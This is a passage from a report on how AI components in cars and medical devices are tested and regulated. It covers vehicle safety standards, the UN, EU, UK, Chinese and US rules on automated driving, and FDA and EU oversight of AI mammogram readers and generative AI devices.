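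Making a full audit a condition of approval would therefore keep every such reader out of use for now, including one that found more cancers in a randomised trial without raising the false-alarm rate. That would be a lot to give up for a guarantee that nobody can yet provide. Konrad and colleagues have the better argument about what should decide approval, but their outside checks work best on problems that somebody has thought of. If a developer suspects that a reader relies on the marker, painting it out of several thousand images is an easier and more convincing test than analysing circuits. Internal analysis is more useful for finding features to suspect, as when it identified heart-monitor leads and image borders in the chest X-rays.

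How much a reviewer should trust such a search depends on how often it finds real shortcuts. Suppose it detects 60% of them and raises a false alarm for 10% of readers that have none. It is then six times as likely to report a shortcut in a reader that has one as in a reader that doesn't (0.6 compared with 0.1). It is only 2.25 times as likely to find nothing in a reader without a shortcut as in a reader with one (0.9 compared with 0.4). At these rates, a reported shortcut should count as a defeater that the developer must answer with an output test, whereas finding none is only weak evidence that the reader is sound. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of these methods. None of the studies described here measured detection rates for a medical device, but developers could do so by training readers with planted shortcuts and counting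 how many an independent team finds.

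## What vehicle standards and regulators ask for

Technical standards and law determine whether a manufacturer has to look for shortcuts in its pedestrian detector or prove anything about it. Standards describe how engineers should develop a vehicle, and companies mostly follow them voluntarily. Regulations set out what a manufacturer must show before or after it sells the vehicle. None of the documents described here limits how many pedestrians a detector may miss, so the manufacturer must work out that limit and defend it.

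### Five standards and a missed pedestrian

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian whom its detector never reported. The miss could have several causes, and engineers would consult a different standard for each.

| Standard | Subject | Possible cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A damaged chip corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing is faulty | Low sun behind the pedestrian defeats a working detector |
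| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components | The training data contain too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Content of the safety case | Nobody considered people who cross away from a crossing |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of the whole automated driving system | The car has no second sensor to notice what the camera misses |

At the strictest of the four levels in ISO 26262, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. The detector in the earlier example is allowed to cause one collision every 10 million kilometres, which is one every 400,000 hours at an average speed of 25 km/h. Its limit is therefore 250 times as high as the hardware limit, and it could cause these collisions without any part failing.

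ISO 21448 covers these misses under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Engineers look for weaknesses in the detector and for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion they set themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to learned components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component and its data, and investigate why it makes errors. They might discover that wheelchair users are rare in the training images, but they still have to decide how many images of wheelchair users would be enough.

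UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment of the case. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole vehicle, so engineers can compensate for a weak detector with, for example, a second sensor or a lower speed beside parked vans.

The *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classifies functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262), SOTIF and UL 4600 as "process measures". A company that follows them can show that it worked carefully, but two careful companies could still choose different limits for missed pedestrians.

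### The UN rules and when they take effect

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions under separate treaties. The United States and China have joined only the later treaty.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Legal effect | Binds member countries that do not opt out; they recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country decides how to put into its own law |
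| Who checks the vehicle | An approval authority, before sale | Depends on national law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but binding only where a country has put it into law |

After the June vote, UN Regulation No. 185 must still go through a further procedure before it becomes law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the treaty's members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, expected to be 30 January 2027. Countries that object, or give notice that they will not apply it from that date, will not be bound by it when it takes effect. Reports of the vote can give the impression that both texts are already law, because UN News reported that the forum had adopted the rules, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for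 Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) also gives 24 June as the date of adoption.

The GTR has no equivalent date. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start putting all or part of the GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so has to tell the forum why in writing.

UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN papers on vehicle rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the new framework starts at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. This is a wider scope than the fully driverless vehicles in NHTSA's description of the framework.

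### What a manufacturer has to show under the UN rules

The adopted text keeps the draft's combined goal of matching a competent and careful driver and avoiding unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *UN automated driving regulation*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, discusses the more detailed provisions in its comments on the early 2026 GTR draft. The drafters later amended the UN Regulation's provisions on fallback and data recording, so the final wording may differ in places.

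The draft requires the car to obey traffic rules and not to cause collisions. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which authorities audit. This is a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks, including risks from suppliers. For example, if a supplier changed the camera, these processes should ensure that somebody repeats the detector's tests before the new camera reaches customers.

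The safety case has to describe the system, explain how the design keeps it safe, and support this with claims, arguments and evidence. The small case for the pedestrian detector has roughly this form, but the manufacturer would need many more claims, for example about junctions, software failures and what the car does after a crash.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that each method is credible, and the draft's requirements for simulation even cover the qualifications of individual staff. This scrutiny is reasonable because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and misleading in another. A few dozen braking runs on a track could confirm that the simulated car stops in the right distance. But if simulated pedestrians stand out more clearly than real ones, the detector might miss one in 10,000 in simulation and one in 1,000 on the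 road. Testers would then need about 3,000 real encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Comparing the detector's confidence on matched real and simulated images would probably reveal the problem sooner.

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose scenarios from the car's ODD and safety case, run them in simulation, and include conditions at or beyond the ODD's edge. In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE suggested that authorities could also identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. That power would matter most for omissions like the one in the Uber crash.

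After release, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical events, report other significant events soon after, and send periodic reports on wider trends. According to Connected Automated Driving, vehicles must also have a recorder for safety-relevant data. The Alliance objects that the draft's injury threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy.

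Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has studied warning signs that occur more often. According to a paper indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Such a measure would help identify a car that follows others too closely. It would not reveal that the car's detector had missed a pedestrian if the car calculated distance from that detector's data.

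The text also has unresolved gaps. In another paper in the same index, the UK lists requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. An authority could therefore formally accept a requirement without a clear way to check it.

### How the guidance treats the careful driver

A separate guidance document explains how to apply the rules, and a draft recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) states that the guidance adds no obligations. The revision that UNECE lists leaves the careful driver as a general concept. It would also require manufacturers to explain how they account for national differences, and to select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately.

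Whether a vehicle meets the standard could depend on the city, because a driver who leaves a two-second gap may seem careful in one and obstructive in another. The choice of drivers for comparison also matters, because leaving out drunk and distracted ones makes the standard harder to meet. The revision would require the manufacturer to justify that choice, but two manufacturers could choose differently and both gain approval.

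The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation it explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for the UN forum to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. If UN Regulation No. 185 enters into force on 30 January, authorities may receive their first applications about two months before the guidance is adopted.

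### Rules in the EU, the UK and China

The main difference between national systems is whether an authority checks the driving system before the car goes on sale.

| | Main safety requirement | Check before use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No unreasonable safety risk | Type approval by an authority | Regulation 2022/1426 in force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and better road safety overall | Government authorisation | Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
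| China | A detailed mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026 | Government approval | New vehicle types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
| United States | Federal vehicle standards, none yet for the driving system itself | None in general; the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Work on a performance standard began in March 2026 |

Like the UN rules, the European Union regulation requires a safety management system, checks on simulation and reports from vehicles in use. It also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must consider. Its original 2022 text suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as one possible acceptance criterion. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

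This is the most specific number in these rules. At an average of 30 km/h, it equals one death in 300 million kilometres, less than half the US fatality rate given earlier. To show it with 95% confidence from driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. Manufacturers can therefore use the figure to guide design, but they could not demonstrate it on the road before selling their first cars.

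The UK Act requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The first aim is a standard for the vehicles, and the second is positive risk balance. The imaginary fleet that killed 40 people instead of 100, but hit ten pedestrians whom any attentive driver would have seen, would meet the second aim but probably not the first. The Act also makes a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives.

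China published its standard on 30 July 2026. At a UN meeting in January, its representative said the national rule was based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). One example, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, is that if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An inspector can test this provision directly. It would not help a pedestrian whom the detector misses without any warning, because nothing would trigger the manoeuvre.

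### The United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and federal law does not require approval before sale. NHTSA investigates defects and can require recalls. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards, so its maker does not need NHTSA's permission for the driving software. States may have their own requirements, as California does.

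Vehicles without manual controls often need an exemption, which gives NHTSA more influence over them. NHTSA used to attach conditions to the exemption that stayed fixed for the vehicle's life. Since June 2025, it has planned to start with conditions that suit the system's current abilities and revise them as the system improves or problems appear. For example, a manufacturer might begin with slow vehicles in a small area and later ask to expand.

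NHTSA's 2026 proposals mainly remove obstacles to automated vehicles without manual controls. For example, they would drop the windscreen wiper and defrosting requirements for these vehicles and adapt the brake standard to them. The proposals do not include a test of whether the vehicle detects pedestrians.

NHTSA is at an early stage in developing a standard for automated driving itself. On 10 March 2026, it announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more federal standards. By law, those requirements must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers must be able to check compliance using objective tests. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and will take comments until July 2027. Under an earlier proposal, the *ADS-equipped Vehicle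 Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, NHTSA would evaluate and oversee vehicles whose manufacturers volunteer.

For now, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. It requires companies to report the more serious crashes within five days and certain others monthly. Between June and December 2025, the agency received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. Its follow-up on all crash reports, including those about driver assistance, had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Crash reports can reveal a defect only after vehicles that have it are on the road.

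Crash counts cannot show how safe a fleet is without the distance it has driven. If two companies each reported 50 crashes but one had driven ten times as far, its crash rate would be a tenth of the other's. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, therefore wants companies to report their mileage, and also whether the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

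The US voted for the GTR, but NHTSA would still have to make rules under US law to apply it. Parts of the GTR do not fit the US system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Fixed tests or an argued case

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in remarks recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. US standards have traditionally relied on defined tests that anyone can repeat. The comments NHTSA received on the draft show how important this choice is.

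The Alliance supported the GTR and accepts that safety cases are useful, but it objects to making them a condition of sale in the US. It argues that nobody can measure "competent and careful", that the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough, and that manufacturers could therefore face endless testing. It wants regulators to develop objective performance measures for defined scenarios. It also asserts, without giving evidence, that no authority has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft would require.

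Consumer Reports agrees that the driver comparison needs objective criteria, but it fears that safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless NHTSA or an outside expert evaluates them. The Alliance, by contrast, would allow reviewers from within the company if they are organisationally separate from the developers. Consumer Reports has the better argument here, because a reviewer inside the company still has a stake in the release date.

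UN Regulation 157 requires a car with automated lane keeping, travelling at up to 60 km/h, to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. A fixed test like this gives a clear result and is the same for every manufacturer, and a car that fails it is plainly not good enough. The idea is also popular, with 79% of 2,130 US adults in a Consumer Reports survey supporting a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would.

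Passing such a test provides much less evidence about rare misses. Suppose again that a detector always misses 1% of pedestrians. If testers tried it with 50 different pedestrians, it would have a 61% chance of detecting them all. If they used the same dummy 50 times, it would pass unless the dummy was of a kind it misses. Manufacturers could also tune the detector to a published test. A safety case can include evidence from 30,000 encounters and reasons to expect similar results elsewhere, but only a capable reviewer can tell whether those reasons are sound.

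A fixed test therefore works well as a minimum, supplemented by an argued safety case that is independently reviewed. Consumer Reports recommends a similar combination of enforceable standards and independent verification. The AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules. However, performance requirements still need a way to measure whether they are met.

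The Alliance also objects to the draft's rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Read literally, the rule permits no failures, whereas any acceptance criterion above zero permits some, so the detector's limit of one collision in 10 million kilometres would break it. The Alliance proposes using unreasonable risk as the standard instead. That makes sense for design and testing, because no amount of testing can show that a rate is exactly zero. An absolute rule could still be useful after a crash, because an authority could act on one clear failure without first showing that the whole fleet was unreasonably dangerous.

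US lawsuits may also affect how candid a safety case is. The Alliance warns that courts could order companies to hand over their safety documents, and asks for protection against the use of internal analyses as admissions. Engineers who expect a lawyer to read out their doubts may record fewer defeaters. But any protection would need limits, because complete secrecy would prevent people injured by a car from learning that its maker had known about the fault.

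### Formal proofs and evidence from inside the model

None of these rules requires a formal proof about a neural network or evidence about its internal computations. ISO 26262 comes closest. It recommends, but does not require, formal verification for software at its two most stringent levels. That recommendation suits a brake controller with a written specification better than a detector without one.

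Manufacturers may still include such evidence in a safety case. A proof that the braking software always responds to a reported pedestrian could support one claim, and a test showing that the detector does not rely on crossing stripes could address a doubt about another. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities would judge whether evidence is suitable and could require demonstrations or further tests. They would therefore need staff who can tell whether a proof covers the right property or just one that was convenient to prove.

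Regulators have started to discuss explanations of a model's behaviour because of end-to-end systems such as Wayve's, which use a single network for the whole driving task. Japan has raised concerns at the UN that it is hard to tell how such systems reach decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause. After the Uber crash, investigators could see how the software had classified the pedestrian because it classified objects in a separate step, but a single network might leave no such record.

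Japan then collected the views of governments and companies. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that UN Regulation No. 185 can apply to end-to-end systems, that explaining decisions and finding root causes are important, and that these systems should not be a special case. Japan proposes further work on explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them. Mechanistic methods could help, but recorded sensor data and repeated simulations might often be enough to find what went wrong.

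A UN paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new version that its maker must validate, verify and assess again before release. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies handle data, training, testing and changes, without requiring a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then correct a dangerous detector sooner. But it would be up to the manufacturer to notice if the new version detected more adults but fewer children, unless authorities set tests for each group.

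The UN group responsible for the next phase is due to first meet on 7 December 2026, and its topics include end-to-end systems. Its draft amendments are due in January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so for the next two years or more, manufacturers may have to decide for themselves what to explain about their networks.

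## What medical device standards and regulators ask for

The manufacturer of an AI mammogram reader normally needs permission from the FDA before selling it, whereas a US carmaker certifies its own vehicles. The FDA reviews each device for a stated intended use. It sets few numerical limits on errors, so the manufacturer has to propose most of the performance targets and defend them.

### The mammogram reader in a US submission

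The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Software that helps radiologists find or diagnose cancer is usually in Class II. To sell it, the manufacturer usually files a 510(k) submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI-enabled devices are cleared this way, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

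| Part of the submission | What it could contain for the mammogram reader |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps radiologists find cancer in screening mammograms from listed machines; the radiologist makes the decision |
| Risk class and route | Class II, 510(k), with an older mammogram reader as the predicate |
| Performance testing | Accuracy of the software alone, and a study of radiologists reading the same images with and without it |
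| Labelling | Suitable patients and machines, test results, and situations in which the software may fail |

Substantial equivalence is a weaker goal than a fixed standard of safety. If each new device only had to resemble the last one, small losses could build up over several generations, as they could in a series of non-inferiority trials. The FDA's special controls, extra rules for a particular type of Class II device, partly prevent this. For cancer-detection software, they require evidence that radiologists perform better with the device than without it, but they do not set a minimum sensitivity.

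The intended use also limits the choice of evidence and predicate device. An AI system that signed off normal mammograms without a radiologist would need its own evidence, and a predicate device that only gives advice would probably not be suitable.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what to include in a submission for an AI-enabled device. The guidance covers the whole life of the device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the training and test data, the results for different groups of patients and any plan for monitoring. It also asks how they established the right answers in the test data. For mammograms, the evidence might be a biopsy for each cancer and a later normal screening for each healthy woman.

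Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the guidance was still a draft in early October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the new fiscal year. Even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, one group that commented on the draft objected that it encourages monitoring after release but does not require it. The American Medical Association supported the draft's advice on labelling.

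PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025) describes a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from the 510(k), including software that diagnoses lesions suspicious for cancer. The American College of Radiology says developers would instead have to meet conditions such as monitoring, clearer information for users and limits on which sites receive the software. It urged the FDA to make sure these devices remain safe and effective.

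### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its network may need a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It does not need one for changes that the FDA has already reviewed as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan describes the permitted changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

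A plan for the mammogram reader could look like this, with invented figures:

- Permitted changes: retraining on new images and adding two named X-ray machines.
- Changes that need a new submission: using the reader for women with symptoms, or letting it clear images without a radiologist.
- Test data: 1,000 confirmed cancers and 10,000 normal examinations, from hospitals that supplied no training images.
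- Sensitivity: the 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points against the version that the FDA first authorised.
- Specificity: the interval must rule out a loss of more than 1 point.
- Groups: separate limits apply to women with extremely dense breasts and to each type of machine.
- After a failure: clinics keep the old version.

These limits are workable only if the test set is large enough. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 6% of the cancers. With 1,000 cancers, the interval for the difference in sensitivity extends about 1.5 points either way, so the new version passes if its measured sensitivity is no more than about half a point lower. With 200 cancers, the interval extends 3.4 points either way, and a new version as good as the old one would usually fail. If only 100 of the cancers are in extremely dense breasts, the interval for that group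 extends nearly 5 points either way, so the plan needs either a looser limit for these women or more of their cancers in the test set.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A version that is exactly 2 points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers tried 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

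A plan of this kind commits the manufacturer to an acceptance criterion before it sees the results. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, compares it to software development in which the regulator approves the tests in advance. Device companies want to use these plans more widely. 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation* reports that their trade association has asked the FDA to ensure the plans get product improvements to patients promptly. But a plan covers only foreseen changes, and its test data can become outdated as clinics replace their machines.

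### IEC 62304 and the learned component

Medical device makers usually follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining software. It requires them to plan the work, write requirements, design the software, test it against the requirements, control changes and investigate problems. Software falls into three classes according to the harm it could contribute to, from A (no injury) to C (death or serious injury), and the higher classes have stricter requirements.

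A missed cancer can lead to death, which suggests class C. However, the standard lets manufacturers consider safeguards outside the software, so a manufacturer might argue for a lower class because a radiologist also reads the image. That argument depends on the radiologist judging the image independently, and radiologists who see an AI's suggestions often follow wrong ones.

Much of the standard suits the ordinary code around the network. For example, an engineer can specify that the software must reject images from unlisted machines, then write the code and test it. The requirements on changes are useful for the network too, because the manufacturer needs to know which weights and training data belong to each version.

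The fit is poor in three places:

- For class C, developers must design each software unit in enough detail to implement it correctly. A programmer can do this for the code that trains the network, but nobody designs the individual weights.
- When users report a fault, developers look for its cause and correct it. A missed tumour may have no faulty line of code behind it, and retraining to find that tumour may cause the network to miss others.
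- Developers must check published lists of known faults in software from outside suppliers. A network that another company has already trained may come without such a list.

The standard also has no requirements for training data, which largely determine what the network does. So a manufacturer could follow IEC 62304 and still train its reader on too few women with dense breasts.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

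These difficulties increase when a device produces free text. A mammogram reader that gives a score from 1 to 10 has a limited set of outputs, but a generative model could write a report and answer a doctor's questions about it in countless ways. In a discussion paper on generative AI devices released on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing of a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

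The FDA presents *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a request for comments. The document is not draft guidance, sets no expectations for evidence and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. In October the FDA listed draft guidance on generative AI among its priorities for the coming year.

The paper rates each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps: it gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples:

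| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Functions for patients may be rated as more serious because patients often can't check the answer. The law firm WSGR adds that even a simple measurement can be risky if the user can't tell whether it is correct.

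*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because a more independent device is not necessarily more likely to cause harm. Suppose an autonomous device makes a dangerous error in one case in 10,000, and an advisory device makes one in 100, of which clinicians correct half. The advisory device would cause 50 times as many uncorrected errors per case.

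The FDA is considering an approach to evidence inspired by how doctors qualify. It would start with standard tests (benchmarking) of the finished device, not just of the general-purpose model inside it. The tests would cover ten elements, including recognising emergencies without sending everyone to hospital, staying within the device's role, admitting uncertainty, and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions.

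Public benchmarks can overstate a model's accuracy if the model has seen the questions in training. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the others. It would score 77.5%, although its accuracy on new questions is 70%.

The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. There are five options:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
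2. Run it in a clinic without showing anyone its outputs.
3. Test it with actors playing patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which follows patients from the time the device is used.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that independent organisations might maintain the test data or do part of the assessment.

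Many of the 26 questions are about how to judge these results. The FDA asks how large the studies should be, and whether to compare a device with a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician or the care that patients would get without it. A panel's agreed answer would be a demanding standard for a device that helps people who otherwise wait months for a specialist, but comparing the device with no care at all could make a poor device look acceptable.

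More basically, Lenz points out that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements, but that the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary, which is again the specification gap. A benchmark can show that an AI-written mammogram report agrees with an expert's in 95% of cases, but someone still has to decide which disagreements are dangerous and how many of those are tolerable.

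Generative AI is still rare in regulated devices. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but a built-in fixed protocol determines the medical advice and a clinician supervises the device. This resembles the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

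### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over what the two axes should be used for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using them to plan risk management and evidence, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples because two manufacturers could otherwise rate similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not link its grid to Classes I to III or specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires.

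The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier just because it is for patients. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is reasonable, although patients may act on the information before the appointment.

Another dispute is about the word "competency". The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks, because "competency" could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. The evidence favours this view. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Exam results are a less reliable guide to how a model will handle related problems than to how a doctor will.

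The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of the device's answers, or check whether its performance is getting worse. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues and detects problems that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lower costs before release, but the point about unexpected problems is sound.

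The drawback is that patients encounter the errors first. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer once in 2,000 times, and clinicians review 500 answers a month. They have only a 22% chance of seeing a dangerous one in the first month, and need a year to reach 95%. By then, a device that gives 100,000 answers a month will have given about 600 dangerous ones. Monitoring suits gradual changes and rare, minor errors, but it is a poor substitute for advance testing that could find serious errors. Lenz adds that the FDA has allowed this kind of exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it.

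It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and manufacturers opposed new requirements. Manufacturers know their models best, but they cannot see every local problem. For example, the updated Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in different health systems, which a developer could discover only with the hospitals' data.

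Responsibility becomes harder to assign when another company supplies the underlying model and changes it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier would describe the model's structure, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file but would still have to prove that their own product works. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this.

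### European and UK rules

The European Union regulates the mammogram reader both as a medical device and as an AI system. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed cancer could cause any of these harms, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice of class.

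For all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the device before sale. The manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks and must have a plan for surveillance after release. The regulation sets no limit on missed cancers.

The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, including the mammogram reader, as high-risk. The manufacturer must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep records, and state the device's accuracy in the instructions. The device must also allow effective human oversight. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so the manufacturer should consider whether radiologists will notice the device's mistakes.

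Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers should therefore confirm which rules are in force before planning a release.

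Late standards were a main reason for the postponement. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows one meets the corresponding legal duty. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act. Without these standards, a manufacturer and its notified body have to agree on what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means for a mammogram reader, and another notified body might decide differently.

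The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers work with the regulator and other experts to find out what evidence a new kind of AI device needs. The first round began in 2024 and included a system that summarises radiology reports. The programme lets the regulator study difficult cases before writing general rules, but taking part does not authorise a device for sale. US and UK officials discussed frameworks for generative AI at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

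The two regulators and their Canadian counterpart had already agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators published its own version in 2025. The principles include keeping training and test data separate, testing the clinician and the AI together, and monitoring devices in use. They make a useful checklist but, like the vehicle standards, do not specify how good the results must be.

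### What manufacturers have done in practice

Public records suggest that many AI devices reached the market with limited clinical evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 devices the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The public summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, which use existing data. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a prospective study.

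Prospective studies for surveillance after release were also uncommon. Konrad and colleagues cite a later review in which only 9.0% of FDA documents on AI devices contained one. Both figures come from public documents, which may omit some of what manufacturers told the FDA. A manufacturer may also monitor its device without running a formal study.

A retrospective study can be enough to compare two versions of a radiology AI, but not to show how radiologists will respond to its advice in a busy clinic. The low rate of planned surveillance is more worrying if the FDA intends monitoring after release to make up for weaker evidence before release.

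### Why assurance cases stayed with infusion pumps

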